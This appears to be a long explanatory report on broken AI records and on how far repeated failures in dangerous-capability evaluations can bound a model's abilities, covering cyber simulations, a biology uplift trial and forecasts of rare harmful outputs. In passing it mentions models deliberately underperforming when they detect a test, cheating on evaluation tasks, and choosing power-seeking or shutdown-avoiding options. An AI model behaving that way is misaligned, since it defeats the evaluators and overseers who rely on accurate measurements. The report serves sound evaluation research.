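Even in the easier tiers, no model solved more than 2 per cent of the problems in November 2024, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve the hardest ones for at least several years. The low scores came from only a handful of leading models, most with one published run each.

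The corrections to the benchmark account for little of the rise. Epoch AI changed or removed 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of Tier 4 had been impossible to solve in 2025, the best model would still have solved less than 10 per cent of the rest. A succession of new models broke the level over 14 months. Developers changed training methods, computing power and tools together, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

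### The claim that models had levelled off near GPT-4

In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay arguing that language models were reaching diminishing returns. He pointed out that GPT-4 had been a large advance on GPT-3, but that GPT-4 Turbo, a year later, was only slightly better than GPT-4. Several other companies had produced models about as good as GPT-4, but none much better. Marcus took this convergence as a sign of a limit in the technology.

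The evidence was thin because almost nobody had tried to go further by using much more computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took about 70 times as many operations as training GPT-3. In the 13 months after GPT-4's release, only about half a dozen other models used even half as many operations as GPT-4, and the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used perhaps two and a half times as many. Nobody had released a model with a comparable increase over GPT-4. We would also expect the convergence that Marcus described if competitors were catching up with one leader and spending similar amounts.

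In November 2024, newspapers reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than the company hoped, and Marcus wrote that this confirmed his claim. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Sutskever was referring only to this method, and he expected progress to come from others.

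Models have since far surpassed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but Marcus did not withdraw his view. In 2025 he argued that newer models owed their gains partly to tools such as code interpreters, which he had long said language models would need, and he called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". His view failed within months as a forecast that language-model systems would stay near GPT-4's level, but if the claim is only that pre-training alone gives diminishing returns, the later records do not refute it, because developers had added training in reasoning.

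### What broke these records

| Record or level | How long it held | Serious attempts | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA factoring, 829 bits | 6.5 years | Hardly any | Cheaper computing with a known algorithm |
| 4×4 matrices, 49 multiplications | 56 years | Many, but uncounted | A new search method |
| ARC-AGI, human-level scores | 5 years | Thousands, few with large models | A new training method and more computing per puzzle |
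| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 months | A few per new generation of models | A succession of better models |
| GPT-4's level | About a year | About half a dozen of similar size | Better models, later with training in reasoning |

AI systems broke one of the five records mainly through computing power, two mainly through a new method, and two through new models that combined both. None of the records was broken just by repeating the old kind of attempt more often, although Greenblatt's 8,000 programs per puzzle came fairly close to that.

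Five cases are too few to give a reliable proportion, and the categories overlap. AlphaEvolve's new method was a way to make a very large number of useful attempts, and the RSA agents reduced the computing needed by writing better code. Still, in all five cases, the conditions had changed by the time the record fell.

### Correcting for the records that AI did not break

These cases are well known because the records fell. To estimate how often AI breaks the records it attempts, we need a list compiled before anyone knew the results.

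Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication and reported all the results. It beat the best known algorithm for 14 sizes, including the famous 4×4 case, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. The old record therefore survived in about three cases out of four.

OpenAI's figures allow a rougher estimate for research mathematics. By late November 2026 it had published 730 manuscripts, mostly by an unreleased model, in 375 series. The model had received about 4,000 research questions, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report. If each series answers one question, about 9 per cent of the questions led to a published result. The success rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out correct answers it found uninteresting. It would be lower for famous problems if most of the successes came from easier questions. Each selected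 result took an average of about three hours of computing at the ChatGPT Pro level, so many of the unanswered questions may have had only a brief attempt.

Several records that AI systems have worked on were still standing in December 2026. One is Julian Laderman's 1976 algorithm, which multiplies 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve matched it but did not beat it. The record of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices also stands. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the number of additions and other operations that take little computation, but does not claim that its algorithms are optimal. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, remained open on 5 December, as Eisele notes. A research version of Claude had settled a related algebraic question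 the month before.

The RSA challenge is useful here because its list of numbers is decades old, so nobody could have chosen them for being easy for AI. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the challenge, Lu factored another number, RSA-270, in November 2026. It has 895 bits, one too few for the record. The next, RSA-280, would take about 2.4 times as much work as RSA-896. Larger ones have also survived, for very different reasons:

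| Number | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU-years at the price of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-280 | 2.4 times | 70 |
| RSA-1024 | 30 times | 900 |
| RSA-2048 | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

Ten thousand GPUs could factor RSA-1024 in a little over a month, if the estimate is right, so it remains unbroken mainly because nobody has chosen to factor it in public. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that agents have since found a cheaper way to factor keys of that size. No cluster could factor RSA-2048 with known methods. Both numbers are unbroken, and we can tell which one is within reach only because we know how the computation required grows with the size of the number.

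### Records that nobody can break

A few records have been proven optimal. Such a proof is much harder to find than a record, because it has to rule out every possible better algorithm instead of producing one example. Strassen's method multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications, and it was proven in 1971 that six are not enough, so no AI system will break that record.

Laderman's 23 has now also been proved to be the minimum, though only for arithmetic over F₂. During 2026, several groups raised the lower bound over F₂ step by step. The first result, by C. Wang, used an automated method that split the problem into 496 classes and showed that at least 20 multiplications were necessary. In October, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) excluded 22, the last possibility below Laderman's number. His 50-year-old record was therefore the ceiling over F₂. The best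 lower bound that holds for every kind of arithmetic is still 19, so an algorithm with 22 multiplications may exist for ordinary numbers.

In 2019, Marijn Heule, Manuel Kauers and Martina Seidl used computer searches to find more than 17,000 different ways to multiply 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications, but none with 22. Finding so many algorithms tied at 23 is better evidence of a ceiling than the age of Laderman's algorithm. That evidence could still have been misleading, because the searches may all have been bad at finding the kind of algorithm that 22 multiplications would require.

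Matrix multiplication also has a record for very large matrices. The number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, so a lower exponent ω means faster multiplication. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight with the schoolbook method, which has an exponent of 3, and by seven with Strassen's, which has an exponent of about 2.81. By 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached 2.3755. Over the next 34 years, researchers lowered the exponent by only about 0.004.

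Most specialists believed that the true exponent was 2, which would mean that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing them down. A curve fitted to those results would have put the limit at about 2.37, but the specialists had good reason to distrust that plateau. In 2014, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of the Coppersmith–Winograd approach could never get below 2.3078. The slow progress was therefore much stronger evidence of a limit to that approach than of a limit to how fast matrices can be multiplied.

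The plateau ended in early October 2026, when OpenAI published an algorithm with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. That one step lowered the record almost 30 times as much as the previous 34 years of work had. Shpilka (2026) then explained the result and gave an explicit version of the algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a preprint claiming that no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof runs to 111 pages and that a computer has checked part of it. If the rest is also correct, the exponent of 2 that most specialists expected is impossible, and the new record had been at the ceiling for about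 seven weeks before OpenAI released the proof.

Even then, the bound would apply only to the number of multiplications and divisions, which would be at least n^(9/4)/2, rounded up, for n×n matrices. That is three for 2×2 matrices, where the true minimum is seven, and 12 for 4×4 matrices, where the record is 48. We would therefore learn almost nothing from a theorem that settled the exponent about whether somebody will find a 4×4 algorithm that uses 47.

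Conjectured limits also differ from proven ones, because they can rest on little more than a long run of failures. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the basic logic problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of simple conditions. It holds that the time needed must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of values. Decades of work had produced faster algorithms, but all of them took exponential time. Many researchers accepted the hypothesis and used it to derive limits for hundreds of other problems.

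Computer-checked proofs, including one from Anthropic, refuted it in October 2026. Less than 24 hours later, *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rousseau, 2026) used part of the same technique to factor whole numbers. The best guaranteed method had needed about N^(1/5) steps to factor a number N. For large enough N, the new method needs fewer steps than any fixed power of N, however small. RSA keys are no easier to break as a result, because the number field sieve already appears to be that fast in practice, although nobody has proved that it always is.

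Nobody has proved that RSA-2048 must be hard to factor. The estimate of a trillion GPU-years assumes the best published algorithm, and it would no longer hold if somebody found a better one.

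## What does repeated failure on a dangerous-capability test show?

We can estimate how much computing it would take to factor RSA-2048 with known methods, so we don't have to judge its difficulty from the fact that nobody has done it. We have no such estimate for most dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can only run a test many times, count the failures and work out how often the model might still succeed.

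### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n, which is very small when p is large. A run of failures therefore rules out high success rates. To find the usual 95 per cent bound, we look for the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

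(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all failures | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of the same result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. More failures would lower the upper bound on its success rate, but never to zero, and even a very low rate could matter if people made millions of attempts.

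"95 per cent confidence" means that if the rate were at the bound or higher, the test would have produced at least one success at least 95 per cent of the time. It does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what we believed before the test.

The same arithmetic applies to reliability, with successes and failures swapped. According to METR (2026), measuring which tasks a model can complete 99 per cent of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Running a few tasks many times would not be enough.

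### Why 300 runs may not be 300 trials

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 30 times on each of ten tasks, and all 300 runs fail. If luck in each run decides the outcome, the model's success rate is probably below 1 per cent. But if the model either can or cannot do a given task, the last 29 runs on each task add no information. The evaluator then has only ten trials, and the model might be able to do up to 26 per cent of tasks of this kind.

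Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often divide the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With 30 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs are worth about 77 independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 19.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns that this correction is only approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published HiBayES, a framework for analysing nested results of this kind. But if every run fails, the results contain no information about the correlation, so evaluators have to estimate it from other data, such as results from models that solve some of the tasks.

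Counting trials is also difficult when people probe a model by hand. If an expert writes a hundred prompts, basing each on the model's previous answer, Kaur counts the session as one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, for example with a different expert who has not seen the first session.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make these corrections. In one test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts produced a harmful answer. Readers can work out a rate per prompt, but not per answer, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another.

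*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would fill some of these gaps. Developers would report the number of test items, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, and what result, if any, would rule out the capability.

### Tests too small to support their conclusions

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats the absence of a capability as a claim that needs its own evidence. The evaluator first chooses a threshold, such as a 1 per cent success rate, and may then claim that the model is below it only if the results would be unlikely for a model at or above the threshold.

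The **power** of such a test is the chance that it will support the claim when the claim is true. With a 1 per cent threshold, a test of 100 trials has no power, because even 100 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 3 per cent. With 299 trials, the test supports the claim if every trial fails. But a model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent would succeed at least once in about a quarter of such tests, and the evaluator could not then clear it. If the evaluator instead plans 473 trials and allows one success, the chance of clearing that model rises from 74 to 92 per cent.

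Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the tests were too small to show it.

Evaluators can run fewer trials by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is absent, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's version of this method needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average. Testing many capabilities requires more trials for each one, since every test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. To keep the overall chance of such a mistake at 5 per cent across ten capabilities, the simplest correction requires 528 clean trials per capability instead of 299.

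### Harms too rare to test for

Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift our belief between two possibilities: that a model produces harmful output at some rate p, or that it does so at half that rate. The answer depends on how likely the result is under each. For n clean prompts, the ratio of the two probabilities is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

If a model gives harmful answers to either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of prompts, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answer is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with either rate would often produce it.

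| Higher rate, p | Clean prompts needed to favour p/2 by 2 to 1 | By 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. For any rate p below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result from that many prompts would favour p/2 over p by less than 2 to 1. She concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms this rare. The boundary depends on her assumptions. Ten times as many prompts would lower it tenfold, and comparing p with zero instead of p/2 would roughly halve the number of prompts needed to reach 2 to 1.

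Her calculations also show that a clean result can be strong evidence when the harm is common enough. At a 1 per cent rate, 520 clean prompts provide about 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a run with one observed failure. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1 per cent rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520. Seeing only one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1.

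At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the clean run is still stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The clean run favours the lower rate by 1.7 to 1, while one harmful answer favours the higher rate by only 1.2 to 1. Below about 0.13 per cent, the harmful answer is the stronger evidence. One reproducible example is enough to show that the model can produce the output at all.

Kaur works for the security company APIsec, which might benefit if developers bought more testing, but her formulas are elementary and easy to check. They also show that improving a test can provide more evidence than lengthening it. In one invented example, a team of testers succeeds with 90 per cent of the models that pose an elevated risk and with 10 per cent of those that do not. A single failure by this team favours the safer possibility by 9 to 1. About 4,400 clean prompts would be needed to provide as much evidence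 about a 0.1 per cent harm rate.

To know that the testers would succeed 90 per cent of the time, developers need a **positive control**, a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a failure is surprising.

### Can failures ever give an upper bound?

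All these bounds apply to a model under the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can therefore establish only lower bounds on capability. A success proves that the model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better elicitation, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have got the most out of a model.

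Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give an example from cybersecurity. GPT-4 Turbo at first solved 5 per cent of one class of problems in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it solved 71 per cent with one attempt at each problem and all of them with several. Repeating the original test thousands of times would have made the 5 per cent figure more precise, but it would still have understated what the model could do.

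Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe the problem mathematically. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Tests above the model's true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity r, the chance that the estimate falls short by more than d is

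e^(−rd),

and the average shortfall is 1/r. If part of the scale has no tests, the shortfall grows by the full amount of any progress the model makes there. Real dangers may not fit on one scale, but the model shows how an estimate can stay flat while capabilities rise.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. To assess misuse by people, evaluators don't have to find everything a model can do, as long as they get more out of it than attackers could. Evaluators may have advantages, such as permission to train the model further or access to versions without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough, and note that evaluators lose much of this advantage if attackers obtain the model itself. The exception doesn't cover AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no evaluator elicited.

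OpenAI tried this kind of strong elicitation before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even then, it performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. That is much better evidence for an upper bound than failures by the unmodified model would have been. However, outsiders can keep modifying the model for years, with methods that did not exist when OpenAI tested it. The upper bound also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

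A safety margin can also support an upper bound. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to increase the risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could add to that risk, picks the easiest ones, and chooses test tasks to represent them. If the model cannot do the easiest harmful things, it very probably cannot do the harder ones. AISI adds that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold, since small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more.

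METR used an explicit margin in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then looked for reasons why this might be too low:

| Change to the analysis | Estimated time horizon |
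|---|---|
| None | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven problematic tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |

METR also projected how far OpenAI's models might improve by April 2026. Its worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it expected most reasonable projections to stay below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too short for AI systems to greatly accelerate AI research or survive independently of humans, the two risks it was studying. The conclusion assumed no sudden break in the trend and relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify.

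Measuring such margins became harder within months. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range extended far beyond 20 hours, though this did not contradict the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

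A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects that it is taking a test, which would make its failures weaker evidence of inability.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures cannot prove an upper bound, but a decision to release a model does not require proof. A bound can be credible if skilled people have tried hard to get the model to succeed and the remaining margin is larger than the gains that better elicitation usually brings. In the GPT-4 Turbo example, that gain was at least 66 percentage points, so a margin of a few points would not have made a bound credible.

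### A UK test that every model failed until April 2026

AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated cyberattack that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, gives the number of attempts by eight earlier models, none of which completed it. Claude Mythos Preview then succeeded in three of its ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

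| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rates still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 each | 0 | Up to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 each | 0 | Up to 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |

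The earlier models made 95 attempts in all. Treating these as 95 independent trials of "AI" would have put the success rate below about 3 per cent. At that rate, three or more successes in the next ten attempts would happen only about three times in a thousand. The calculation failed because the next model was better than the earlier ones, so its attempts came from a different distribution.

The bounds for individual models were much looser. Claude Opus 4.6 failed ten times, which is compatible with a success rate of 20 per cent. If it and the first version of Mythos Preview had been equally good, Mythos Preview would still have had all three successes about 10 per cent of the time. The newer version's six successes are much harder to explain by luck, since the same comparison with Opus 4.6 gives a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

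Partial results gave more warning than the unbroken run of failures, because a pass-or-fail score gives a model that stops halfway the same zero as one that completes no steps. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22.

The earlier attempts also had different token limits. AISI let only 40 of the 95 use up to 100 million tokens and capped the rest at 10 million. It found that models kept making progress as the limit rose, and it expected further gains beyond 100 million. Some failures therefore reflect the token limit as well as the model's ability.

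A second simulation, Cooling Tower, also went from unsolved to solved within weeks. Mythos Preview failed it in April, although AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck on parts unrelated to the industrial systems the test was meant to assess. In early May, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 had also failed and that no model had yet passed. Later that month, AISI announced that the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in three of ten attempts. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what AI can do, even without a new release.

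Passing these tests does not show that a model could break into a well-defended organisation, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

To measure how much a model adds to what people can already do, researchers need to compare people who have its help with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on a series of tasks that together represent steps in producing a virus.

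The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the main result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

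The interval is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard formula, they would have needed roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

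Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Among people with language models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the three central tasks, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. If the models had no effect, a difference that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with language models were also more likely to reach the step.

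Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, and concluded that an effect larger than 2.6 was unlikely. This is a useful upper bound on the average help these novices received, but it depends on the assumption that easy and hard tasks are similar enough for results on one kind to be evidence about the other. The range also includes a doubling of the success rate, which might be enough to concern a regulator.

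The novices may not have got the most out of the models either. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse. Those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. More skilled users might have gained more, and the trial ended in August 2025, before developers released any of the models that passed AISI's simulations.

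## Can a small number of attempts predict what many more would produce?

If a model succeeds on each try with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding on each try, its chance of at least one success is 1 per cent after ten tries, 9.5 per cent after 100, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. An evaluator who stops at ten will almost certainly see only failures and may report that the model cannot do the task.

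Researchers call this quantity **pass@k**. It matters most when somebody can recognise a success, for instance by running a program's tests, or when a single success is enough to do harm. To estimate it, researchers usually generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The estimate cannot look beyond n tries, and if all n answers are wrong, it is zero for every k. Predicting further requires an assumption about success rates too small to have shown up yet.

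### Why averages over many tasks rise more slowly

The formula describes one task, but benchmarks mix easy and hard ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the model solved an average of 7.4 per cent of the problems on a single try. The table compares its results over more tries with what the formula would give if the model had a 7.4 per cent chance of solving each problem on each try.

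| Tries per problem | Problems solved | If every problem had a 7.4% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 26.4% | 71% |
| 64 | 36.9% | 99% |
| 256 | 53.3% | Almost 100% |

The model solves the easy problems within a few tries, and after that more tries help only with the hard ones. Going from 64 tries to 256 mostly adds solutions to problems that the model gets right about once in 100 tries. How fast the score keeps rising therefore depends on how many problems have very low success rates, which is hard to estimate from a few tries per problem.

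Suppose two models always solve the same ten of the 100 tasks on a test. On each of the other 90, the first model has no chance of success and the second has a one-in-1,000 chance on each try. With ten tries per task, there is a 41 per cent chance that the second model fails all 900 tries on the hard tasks and gets the same results as the first. After 3,000 tries per task, the first model would still have solved ten tasks, while the second would have solved about 95.

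### Forecasting from the ten highest-risk queries

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast bad behaviour that is too rare to appear in the test. The method measures how close each test query came to producing the behaviour, rather than only counting failures.

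Each test query has an **elicitation probability**, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. A model that refuses a request on one try may comply once in 10,000 tries. If the behaviour is producing a particular sentence, researchers can calculate this probability without sampling 10,000 answers, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

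They then convert each probability p into a score,

−ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million becomes a score of −2.6, 1 per cent becomes −1.5 and 50 per cent becomes 0.4. Unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, the scores have no upper limit, so they are easier to extrapolate.

Next, they take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and one in 100 reaches the tenth-highest. The theorems about extreme values suggest that far enough into many tails, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues therefore fit the line

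ln(share of queries) = a × score + b

to the ten points, where a is negative. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability.

In an invented example, one query in 100 scores −2.5 or higher and one in 1,000 scores −2.2 or higher. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.3 to the top score:

| One query in | Score | Chance of the behaviour per answer |
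|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.6 | 0.7% |

A developer who read one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the worst query out of 100,000 would produce the behaviour about once in 140 answers.

The total risk can be high even if each query carries little risk. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

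### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information that another model had written. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to treating −ln p as log-normal. Ordinary queries influence that fit far more than extreme ones do.

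They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one such answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, which is large but smaller than the log-normal fit's 2.4, a factor of about 250. The errors were also uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the rest must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average.

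The direction of the errors also matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line through the top ten values gave an underestimate in 34 per cent of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72 per cent.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence as a stand-in for harmful help, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and searched them for telling keywords. The average error fell to 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities in that test were higher, which left less room for very large errors.

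They also forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, depending on the developer's instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. A developer would most need a forecast when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50 per cent, and in those cases the errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points.

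### Measuring rare answers directly

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to each of five small models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. For each request, they compared the model's single most likely answer with 10,000 sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | With 10,000 answers each |
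|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost equally safe in the first column but very different in the second. Some of the increase could come from harmless answers that the grading program wrongly flagged as harmful. If it made this mistake on one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer within 10,000 tries. But if such mistakes were equally common for every model, they could explain at most Olmo's 17.9 per cent, so most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 per cent must be real.

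Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used **importance sampling**. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. Suppose the altered version gives a certain harmful answer once in five tries and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each appearance then counts as 1/2,000 of a success. In 500 samples the answer appears about 100 times, and dividing 100/2,000 by 500 recovers the original rate of one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding the answer at least once in 500 tries. In their tests, the method matched the estimates from full sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

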